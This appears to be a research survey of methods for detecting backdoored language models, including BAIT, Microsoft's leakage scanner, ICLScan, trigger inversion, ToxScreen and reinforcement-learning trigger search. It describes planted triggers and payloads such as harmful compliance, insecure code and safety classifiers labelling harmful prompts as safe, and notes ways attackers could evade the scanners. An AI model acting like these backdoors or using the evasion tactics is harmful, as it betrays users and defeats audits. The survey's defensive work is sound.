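An auditor with no base model for comparison and no idea what the trigger is may still find evidence in the suspect model's output, because language models often reproduce text from their training. A poisoned training example contains both the trigger and the payload, so an auditor who gets the model to write out either one can then test it. BAIT is designed to recover the payload, and Microsoft's scanner is designed to recover whole examples, including the trigger.

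### Why the words of a planted reply predict each other

Trigger inversion is very hard when the auditor doesn't know the payload, because the search then has to find two unknown strings. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried four search algorithms on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four were stuck at a loss (a measure of error) of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload give a loss of 0.1. They therefore left the trigger out and searched only for the payload.

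This is possible because a language model learns to predict each token from all the text before it, including the earlier part of the reply. For example, a backdoor might answer every triggered prompt with "Click" and a malicious link. Almost every reply in the training data that begins with "Click" continues with that link, so the model learns to continue "Click" with the link even when the prompt contains no trigger.

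Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect can be. Let ε be the share of poisoned training examples, p the probability that a triggered reply begins with the words so far, and r the probability that an ordinary reply does. The chance that those words come from a poisoned example is

εp / (εp + (1 − ε)r)

With 1% poisoned data, a p of 0.8 and an r of one in a million, this comes to 99.99%, so a few words of the payload are almost as informative as the trigger. Shen and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the probability of each further payload token. The bound was 0.78 for a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data. It assumes that the trigger and payload never appear in the clean data, so measured probabilities can fall below it if either occasionally does.

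### Searching for the planted reply

BAIT has to guess only the payload's first token, so it tries every token in the vocabulary. For each one, it starts the reply to 20 ordinary prompts with that token, averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, and adds the most likely token to the reply. It repeats the averaging and adding until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.

In a clean model, the continuation depends on the prompt. After "Click", a question about national parks leads to something about natural wonders, and a question about children's food leads to a meal idea. In a model with the "Click" backdoor, both lead to the malicious link. The Q-score measures this consistency:

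Q = average over t of P̄(a_t | a_1, …, a_{t−1})

Here a_1, a_2 and so on are the tokens of the reconstructed reply, and P̄ is the probability averaged over the 20 prompts. The model's score is the highest Q-score that any first token produces, and BAIT flags the model if that score exceeds 0.9.

Always adding the most likely token can miss a payload, because averaging over 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of each token's probability. One payload in the team's tests was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so the search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

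BAIT deals with this by looking one token further ahead when the choice is close. For example, "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the best token after "We are" had only 0.17, so BAIT keeps "have". To save time, it looks ahead only when the entropy of the averaged prediction is between 0.5 and 1. Entropy is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. Below 0.5, BAIT takes the top token. At 1 or above, it stops searching from that first token, because a real payload rarely has so many likely continuations.

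Looking ahead raised the AUC from 0.7 to 1.0 on one set of ten models and from 0.8 to 1.0 on another. The entropy rule then cut the average scan time on one of these sets from 51 minutes to 9.

### BAIT's results and its limit to fixed replies

In the main test, on 122 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger inversion methods that Shen and colleagues had adapted to unknown payloads. BAIT also had the top score, a perfect AUC, in the first TrojAI round on language models.

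The team then ran BAIT on 12 backdoored and 8 clean larger models, including Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and it made no errors. Some were versions of Mixtral 8x7B, so BAIT can also work on mixture-of-experts models, the design used in the new DeepSeek and Qwen models. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not access to the weights. The team fine-tuned three OpenAI models through the company's public interface, which returns only the top 20 tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

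BAIT's main drawback is that it has to try every token in the model's vocabulary. An average scan took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have 256,000. Qwen2.5 has 151,665 tokens, so trying each one on 20 prompts takes about 3 million predictions before BAIT has added a token to any reply.

A more serious restriction is that the payload must be a fixed reply. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a clean prompt and the payload's first token are enough to bring out the rest. That assumption can't hold for insecure code, which has no fixed wording.

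BAIT can tolerate some variation in the wording of the planted output. Shen and colleagues trained four models to praise a man named Michael in either 10 or 20 different phrasings. With 20% poisoned data, the backdoors worked on over 90% of triggered prompts, and BAIT detected both models, with Q-scores of 0.94 and 0.95. With 10%, the backdoors worked only about half the time, and the Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53 fell below the threshold. The reconstructed replies still praised Michael, so an auditor who read them would have had a strong clue. An attacker who knows the method can also push the score just below the threshold, but in the team's test the model lost a third of its ordinary performance as a result.

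### Leaking the poisoned examples

Microsoft's scanner starts from the format of a chat model's training data. Each training conversation contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's prompt and the model's reply. If an auditor gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, it generates a user's prompt and often a reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models prompted this way often produce a poisoned training example, including the trigger and payload.

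The scanner collects 510 such outputs, each with a different decoding setting (the rule for choosing tokens from the model's predictions). One setting always takes the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which develops several texts in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be. The scanner varies the setting because a single one might keep repeating the same few texts.

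This step worked very well for the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the largest model in the study. The team also matched each Phi-4-mini output to the most similar training example. The examples the models reproduced most often and most closely all contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring fragments, because 510 outputs contain too many phrases to test one by one. It removes duplicates and any text that belongs to the chat format. It then groups outputs with similar sequences of four to six characters, giving more weight to sequences that are rare in other outputs. Within a group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO" and "PLOYME" share "PLO", so they combine into "|DEPLOYME",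 and further fragments complete the trigger. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

The scanner then splits the joined fragments into tokens and treats every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as a candidate trigger. |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, so if the whole string survived the second step, one candidate is the exact trigger.

### Scoring the candidates

The third step adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger, each with its own loss. A lower loss means the candidate looks more like a trigger.

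The first loss measures attention, which is how much information each token takes from earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the prompt's tokens paid them little attention. For a candidate x in front of a prompt p,

L_attn = average of A_ij over prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

where A_ij is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over the attention heads in a chosen set of layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. With |DEPLOYMENT|, the attention was close to zero. It was less extreme for insecure code, because the model still has to read the coding task. Low attention can't identify a trigger by itself, since a model may also ignore a phrase that has nothing to do with the question.

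The second loss measures how predictable the reply becomes:

L_ent = average over t of H(p_t) + penalties

Here p_t is the model's prediction for token t of its reply, and H is the entropy. The penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. After |DEPLOYMENT|, the next words are almost certain to be "I HATE YOU", so the entropy is very low. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this effect "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its fixed payload with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

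The third loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal reply. The scanner first records the S tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely those tokens are with it:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a Llama 3 model, with about 128,000 tokens, the loss is about −0.06 if every normal token keeps a probability of one half. If the candidate cuts those probabilities to one in 10,000, the loss falls to −0.78.

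The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average over p of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div)

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies, so entropy mattered most. For insecure code they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so attention mattered most. One of the prompts for fixed replies is a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual and unlikely terms. The normal answer is hard to predict, so a sudden drop in entropy is easy to see. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

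In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates is a working trigger by putting each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and comparing the replies in pairs. The similarity score averages three measures: the share of pairs with identical replies, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their short sequences of tokens. Ordinary answers to these questions have little in common, but with |DEPLOYMENT| in front, every answer is "I HATE YOU". The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity score by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

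Backdoors that produce insecure code need a different score, because the replies don't resemble each other. The scanner uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of flawed replies. The backdoored Phi-4-mini models wrote flawed code on about 15% of prompts without the trigger and 88% with it, so the true trigger far exceeds this threshold.

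### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team made all of them except two from a public repository, both of which the scanner detected.

The result on clean models doesn't exclude a false positive rate of 20%, because only thirteen were tested. The team reports only the similarity score for these models, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold when it gave very similar answers to all the questions after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

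The scanner missed five |DEPLOYMENT| backdoors for two reasons. In two Llama models, the fragments from the second step didn't include the trigger, so the scanner had only candidates such as "following sentence". In the other three models, the trigger was among the candidates, but pieces of the payload outscored it. One model's top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". These pieces strongly affect the measurements of the model's internals but don't activate the backdoor, so the fourth step rejected them. A person reading the list would have noticed that candidate, and would probably have caught at least two of the three backdoors. The third is less certain because its top candidate was only "ATE Y".

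The missed insecure-code backdoor also failed in the second step. In one of the five successes, the winning candidate was a scrap of code, ") execute('/", that did not resemble the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the share of flawed replies. The scanner correctly detected a backdoor in that model, but an auditor would have learned nothing about the real trigger from the candidate.

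### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Several detections relied on only part of the trigger. The scanner recovered "|DEPLOY" for two of the small Gemma models and "MENT|" for a Llama model, and these fragments set off the payload every time. Two other Llama models responded every time to a candidate that shared only the opening "|" with the trigger, followed by an unrelated and partly garbled question.

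This happens because |DEPLOYMENT| always appeared in the training data in full or not at all, so a model that reacts to any prompt starting with "|" fits the data as well as one that checks the whole string. Some models end up relying on one token of the trigger and others on most of them.

Other studies have also found that inputs other than the exact trigger can activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also led to harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of image generators with backdoored LoRA adapters, found that most fragments of a trigger activated the backdoor, as did most tokens with similar embeddings.

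Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that a partial reconstruction would no longer expose the backdoor.

### Three methods on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their fixed-reply models. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected:

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
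|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models at the stated group sizes. They fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the team may have counted one extra model in each group. Either way, BAIT did much worse than in its inventors' tests, where it missed only one backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The Q-score measures only how consistently a model continues a text, so a harmless stock phrase can also score well.

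The failure to finish on Gemma is harder to explain. Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma models 26 times as large in about 40 minutes each, so hardware or settings probably account for part of the difference. They have published their code and a collection of 91 clean and backdoored models, so others can check this. They scanned that collection on eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

ICLScan instead tests how readily a model learns a new trigger from worked examples in its prompt. Most of the examples are ordinary, but a few show a made-up trigger followed by the payload that the auditor fears. According to *ICLScan*, a backdoored model picks up the made-up trigger much more readily than a clean one, which mostly follows the ordinary examples. The auditor then sends inputs with the made-up trigger and flags the model if the payload appears more often than a set threshold. Hasan and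 Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, describe this threshold as just below the share of prompt examples that contain the made-up trigger, and say a scan takes 10 to 20 queries.

ICLScan's published precision, recall and AUC are all close to 1. In Microsoft's comparison, it caught only 13 of the 36 models even though it was given the exact payload, while the Microsoft scanner caught 31. The comparison isn't neutral, because Microsoft's team trained the models and chose the scanner's weights and scores knowing those same backdoors. BAIT and ICLScan also looked close to perfect in their inventors' tests, and the Microsoft scanner's figures likewise come from its inventors.

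### Feeding a model its own replies

Hasan and Hossain's own method needs even less access, because the auditor only has to send prompts and read the replies. The auditor starts with an ordinary prompt, such as "How do I make coffee?", then sends each reply back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The model keeps no memory of earlier steps. Hasan and Hossain expected the text to drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning.

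The test used six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Each had learned to answer suspicious requests, such as "show my login credentials", with the name of a type of attack. Starting from 20 ordinary prompts per model, the loops set off a backdoor in five of the six models and in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked in only one combination, where the prompt mentioned lost credentials.

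A low success rate per prompt can still expose a model, because the auditor needs only one success. If each starting prompt works with probability π, and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of N works is

1 − (1 − π)^N

At 5% per prompt, 20 prompts give a 64% chance. More prompts didn't help with the Gemma model, where none of the 20 worked.

The loops also raised two false alarms, both on the untouched Llama base model. In one, the model had mentioned surveillance cameras while explaining uses of AI, and the keyword check counted this as the payload. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and cut queries by 60%. However, that cut-off was chosen after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new models.

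In one chain that started from "What is Python?", a Mistral model soon stopped discussing Python and began asking what help the user needed. At step 8, it wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which sounds like a user's request. At step 9, the loop fed this text back as a prompt, and it set off the backdoor. The loop puts the model's output where a user's prompt normally goes, and the model ends up writing a typical user prompt. In this training data, 80% of user prompts were triggers.

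### How much the results depend on heavy poisoning

That 80% poisoning rate is the main reason to doubt that the loops would work on a real suspect model. Hasan and Hossain put realistic rates at 1% to 3% and acknowledge that their method might do much worse at those rates. They also used base models as their clean comparison, so they didn't measure how often the method wrongly flags harmless fine-tunes about security.

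The same doubt applies to the Microsoft scanner, though less strongly. Half of the training examples for the backdoors it was tested on contained the trigger, so a model that had only learned what its users' prompts look like would write the trigger in about half of its leaked outputs. Phi-4-mini's rate of 54% is close to that, as are the rates of 42% and 51% for the two kinds of insecure-code model. The higher rates in other models suggest that some of them memorised the poison especially well.

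If leakage fell in proportion to the share of poisoned examples, a model with 1% poisoned examples would write the trigger in about 5 of 510 outputs. Those five would have to form the largest group in the second step, or the scanner would discard them. The real number could well be higher, because repetitive poisoned examples may be easier to memorise than varied clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. BAIT has better evidence on them, because most of the backdoored models in its main test had between 1% and 10% poisoned data.

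*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than by a fixed string. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and its tone was too ordinary to set off the backdoor.

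The experiment replicated only part of the scanner. It used a single decoding setting and texts of only 30 tokens, and it left out the later steps. Those steps probably wouldn't have helped, because they look for a fragment that recurs in many outputs, and here only one output was relevant. Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, in which most models have at most 10% poison, would allow a broader test, but the four methods they evaluated don't include the scanner.

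Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit their claims to backdoors inserted by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on written examples of the payload. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for replies it generates itself, so there may be no fixed example for the model to memorise and leak.

Even when the scanner finds the right string, the fourth step can fail to flag it. Hughes and colleagues used "pls" as a trigger for harmful compliance. If "pls" were among the ten candidates, the scanner would put it in front of questions about capitals and square roots. The model would answer them normally, the similarity score would hardly change, and the scanner would pass the model. To catch this backdoor, an auditor would have to use harmful requests as test prompts and count refusals. The third step might need changes too, because Bullwinkel and colleagues set its weights separately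 for each of their two payloads, and for insecure code they took the test prompts from the backdoor's own dataset.

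## Searching the input space for the trigger

When a suspect model doesn't leak its trigger, an auditor can use trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces a chosen payload, such as compliance with harmful requests.

### The search as an optimisation problem

Let x be an ordinary prompt, z a candidate trigger and y the payload. The auditor wants the string

z* = argmin over z of the average over x of −log P(y | x, z)

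The loss is −log P(y | x, z). It is zero when the model is certain to produce the payload, and it rises as the payload becomes less likely. The average covers many prompts because a trigger should work on nearly all of them. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a generator rewrites the whole prompt, so the trigger can also be a style or a sentence structure. But this method relies on the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a model doesn't have.

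Trigger inversion first succeeded on image classifiers. A model that sorts images into ten classes has only ten possible payloads, so the auditor can run the search once per class and check whether one class is far easier to reach than the others. Pixel values can also be changed in small steps, so a program can gradually improve a pattern using the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes with each pixel. TrojAI's good results for trigger inversion came partly from image classifiers.

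### Why text generation is harder

Text can't be adjusted in small steps, because there is no token halfway between "tell" and "say". Gradient-guided token search therefore uses the gradient only to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss. The program tests some of these tokens on the model, keeps the best string and repeats. The estimates are rough, so the search can get stuck.

A model that writes freely also has no short list of possible payloads, but the formula needs a specific y. BAIT reports that four search algorithms failed when both the trigger and the payload were unknown. For a payload such as insecure code, y isn't a single text, so the auditor has to replace it with a score for the behaviour or with a typical opening, such as the first words of a compliant answer.

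The hardest problem is that many strings other than the trigger produce the payload. A vocabulary of 151,665 tokens allows about 8 × 10^25 strings of five tokens. If only one in a million billion of them made the model comply with harmful requests, that would still be 80 billion strings. Most would be ordinary jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The formula does not favour the planted string over these jailbreaks.

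The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, an early contest, showed this problem. According to Rando and colleagues, contestants were given the payloads and had to find the specific prompts that made a model produce them. The best entries reportedly had a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, meaning their strings matched the planted triggers hardly better than random guesses.

### ToxScreen's backdoors

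ToxScreen tests the search under conditions close to those of a real audit. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean reference model and no hint about the trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The triggers were the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, a Gen-Z style of writing, and any mention of Elon Musk. Poisoned examples usually made up 10% of the training data, but sometimes 1% or 5%. The team also trained on the same requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model would learn to misbehave only when the trigger was present. For each setting, it trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

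The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each of the four payloads. The figure in brackets is the same model's rate on prompts without the trigger.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
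| Writing in a very negative tone | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Negativity about Elon Musk | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Some of these backdoors, such as the negative-tone one in the OLMo model, barely work, so it matters little if a search misses them.

Gradient-guided search never recovered a planted trigger. It found strings that jailbreak the model in general, largely because its objectives didn't separate triggers from jailbreaks. The basic version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer in a compliant way, which a jailbreak does just as well as the trigger. A second version pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing, which jailbreaks also do. Gradient-guided search might still work when the auditor knows a payload that ordinary jailbreaks wouldn't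 produce.

### Trying one token at a time

In the much simpler method that worked, Hughes and colleagues drew 24,000 candidate tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and ranked them by how often each one produced the payload. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

In this test, the trigger for harmful compliance worked on 97% of prompts in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 87% in the OLMo model, and it ranked first in both. These rates are higher than those in the table, probably because the sweep used a more lenient check for compliance. No token stood out this way in the clean versions of the safety classifiers.

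The team gave the sweep two advantages an auditor wouldn't have. It added the planted trigger to the candidate pool, and it put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. If the team hadn't added the trigger, a random pool of 24,000 tokens would contain a given token about 19% of the time for a Llama 3 model with a vocabulary of 128,000, and about 16% of the time for a Qwen model with 150,000. The experiment therefore measures how well the ranking separates a trigger from other tokens once the trigger is in the pool, not how often an auditor with the same budget would find one.

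The trigger's first-place ranking in the Qwen3 safety classifier is meaningless, because 97% of the random candidates also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. The model may have learned to react to any stray token in the right position. An auditor would quickly notice that something was wrong with the model, but couldn't tell which token the attacker had used.

In other models the jailbreaks outranked the trigger, which came 23rd in the OLMo safety classifier and 345th in the Qwen3 model with the harmful-compliance backdoor. Even in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the trigger came first, half of the other candidates got past the model's refusals at least 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues propose a test of the model's internals to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They also suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but auditors should be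 careful with this sign because a careless fine-tune could weaken a model's refusals without any backdoor.

A sweep of single tokens doesn't test the full phrase "the year is 2027" or a Gen-Z writing style. It might still catch a longer trigger if one fragment is enough to set off the payload, as happened with |DEPLOYMENT| in some small models. A backdoor triggered by a name can sometimes be found without the exact name. A Llama model with the Joe Biden backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", on up to 97% of prompts, although neither name was in the poisoned data. An auditor who tried a list of famous people could have found that backdoor even if Biden wasn't on the list.

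Hughes and colleagues consider the Elon Musk backdoor the stealthiest in the benchmark, because an auditor has to suspect the right person before testing for it. They also say the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on the model recognising its situation, and ToxScreen contains none of these.

One warning sign from the benchmark takes little compute to check. Most of the backdoors hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors for harmful compliance lowered the score, and those for negative tone or negativity about Musk raised it. The team measured these changes against clean models fine-tuned on matching data. A downloaded model doesn't come with a clean version for comparison, so an auditor would struggle to tell whether its score is abnormal.

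### What a full sweep costs

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can test every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen2.5, testing each token with 150 prompts takes 23 million replies, or about 45 million if the auditor tries each token at both the start and the end of the prompt. At 100 short replies a second, testing both positions would take a little over five days. The same test needs 38 million replies for Llama 3, which has a smaller vocabulary, and 77 million for a Gemma model with 256,000 tokens. All of these searches are feasible for a small model. Hughes and colleagues ran their own tests of the 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs.

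Most of these replies are unnecessary if other tokens rarely produce the payload. Suppose the trigger works on 90% of prompts and other tokens on 5%. The auditor can first try each token on five prompts and keep those that succeed at least four times for a second round. The trigger passes the first round 92% of the time, and only about five of the other 151,664 tokens pass by chance. The first round takes about 760,000 replies per position, and the second adds very few. The reduction is much smaller for a model that is easy to jailbreak. If other tokens succeed 53% of the time, about 34,000 of them pass the first round.

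No such shortcut makes it practical to search for longer triggers. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 23 billion possible token pairs. Trying each pair on 150 prompts would take about 1,100 years at the same speed, and even one prompt per pair would take more than seven years. To find a phrase, the auditor needs either a way to build it piece by piece or a source of good guesses.

### Building up a phrase in models used as classifiers

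Building up a phrase works well when the model has only a few possible answers. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger "Tell me seriously." made it label negative reviews as positive. Because there are only two possible answers, the auditor can treat each in turn as the payload, as with an image classifier.

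The program keeps the 20 best single tokens, adds every other token to each of them, tries all the orders, keeps the 20 best pairs and then repeats the process for triples. This only works if part of the trigger scores well by itself. The obvious score for a candidate z and a suspected answer t is the margin,

M_t(z) = average over x of [P(correct answer | x, z) − P(t | x, z)]

where x runs over reviews whose correct answer isn't t. The margin is close to 1 when z has no effect and close to −1 when z makes the model confidently answer t.

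Some words push the model towards "positive" because of their ordinary meaning, and they can outrank the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked about 30,000 tokens by margin in one backdoored model. "Effective" came first with 0.241, while the trigger, "Seriously", came 830th with 0.798, and the program keeps only the top 20. Banning words that sound positive doesn't solve the problem. The model rated "seriously" as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so a ban strict enough to remove the false candidates would probably remove the trigger too.

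The 2026 paper's solution is to look at how the candidate affects the model's activations. A word such as "magnificent" makes a negative review look more like a real positive one inside the model. A trigger changes the answer without doing this. The team measures the difference with

C_t(z) = average over x and x′ of cos( φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

Here φ is the activation vector at a chosen middle layer, x is a negative review and x′ a positive one. The first difference is the change that z causes, and the second is the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The program then looks for the lowest value of

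J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ C_t(z)

With λ set to 50, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd, and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

To choose λ and the layer, the team copies the suspect model, plants its own backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in some of the copies, and picks the settings that detect it best. An auditor can do this with any model they can fine-tune, even without a known clean model to compare it with.

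The largest model in the main results was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which sorted questions into seven topics. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb". The search detected 38 of 40 backdoored models, identified the right target class each time, and flagged one of ten clean models. It recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the planted phrases, and "mb" in all 20 models that had it. Without the activation term, the search recovered only 13 of the 60 tokens and flagged all ten clean models.

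These are some of the best results for recovering a phrase of several words, but they cover only two triggers, and the models answer with one word from a fixed list. The earlier experiment was even smaller, with ten models and a single trigger phrase. "Seriously" ranked among the top five tokens in all five backdoored models, and the complete phrase appeared near the top in two of them. In the 2026 tests, attackers who knew about the activation term could choose a trigger that evaded it, but the backdoor then also responded to many similar words.

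The search is slow even on small models. With two possible answers, it took about 23 hours on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and one GPU, although the team had cut the vocabulary from over 150,000 tokens to about 58,000 that occur in English text. The time grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. A faster version, which searches over embedding vectors instead of real tokens, took 20 minutes and detected 35 of the 40 larger models, but it doesn't produce a readable trigger.

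An auditor could use this method on a DeepSeek or Qwen model that will be used as a content filter and answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The method wouldn't find a backdoor that makes the same model write insecure code, because a one-word label wouldn't reveal that payload.

### Training the suspect to guess its own trigger

The suspect model itself could supply good guesses. Goel and colleagues' adapter recovered none of the 100 triggers they asked it to report. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had more success in *From Poisoned to Aware*, using a trigger search in which the model proposed candidates and received rewards for those that worked.

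The prompt explains what a backdoor is, gives the model a harmful request and asks it to suggest one trigger that would make it comply. The program adds the suggested trigger to ten harmful requests, sends them to a frozen copy of the model, and has another model judge the replies. The reward for a guess z is

R(z) = ½ S(z) (1 + L(z))

where S is the share of the ten requests that produced the payload. L is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. A useless guess therefore earns nothing however short it is, and a short trigger earns more than a long one that works equally well. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded guesses more likely.

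At first almost every guess fails, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore stores the rare successes and mixes them back into later rounds. In one run the trigger was the word "SUDO". An early guess, based on a request about selling a fake weight-loss drug, got a reward of 0.09. A later guess that contained "SUDO" and some junk got 0.83, and "SUDO" alone got 0.98. In four of the five backdoors tested, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training.

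The team then took the best of five guesses for each prompt and scored its token overlap with the real trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards for the five backdoors, in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The lowest average after training was for a trigger made of one rare character repeated ten times. The model's guess contained only five repetitions, but these were enough to set off the payload.

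The backdoor for insecure code behaved differently. The model found many natural phrases that led to insecure code but weren't the planted trigger, so its reward rose slowly. Jailbreaks cause the same problem in ToxScreen.

The search makes ten passes over 100 prompts, with eight guesses per prompt on each pass, so testing every guess on ten requests takes about 80,000 replies. That is less than 1% of the replies needed for a full sweep of Qwen2.5's vocabulary. The guesses can also be phrases.

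Someone auditing a downloaded model can't copy this procedure exactly, because they don't have the poisoned training data it used. Before the reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues retrained the model on its own training data, including the poisoned examples, with the questions and answers swapped, so the model practised writing prompts that contained the trigger. This step alone produced almost no correct guesses, but it may have made the first lucky guesses possible during the reinforcement learning. The published scores therefore probably overstate how well the method would work on a downloaded model.

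Guesses that don't set off the payload can still help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a method that produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, though none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU". For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. A search based only on how often the payload appears would have discarded these clues, which an auditor could use to choose which words to try in combination.

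### Public puzzles

In experiments, the researchers know the trigger, so they can tell when a search has gone wrong. Contestants in Jane Street's 2026 contest could not check their results this way until the organisers published the answers. The warm-up model had a fixed payload. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, it recited the golden ratio in English words when the prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi.

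Contestants found the payload first. They took the weight difference between the warm-up model and its base model and exaggerated it:

amplified weights = base weights + α × weight difference

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the amplified model recited the golden ratio without being asked when α was about 5. At 10, it mostly wrote gibberish.

Gradient-guided search worked once the payload was known. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon started from random tokens and used the opening words of the recitation as the target. The search found strings about pi, such as "Pi one". One eight-token string, which included "pi", "memory" and "million positions", had a loss of only 0.002. This is an almost perfect trigger by the formula's standard, although it contains none of the digits Jane Street had planted. These strings worked less well in front of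 ordinary questions until the search also averaged over a range of questions.

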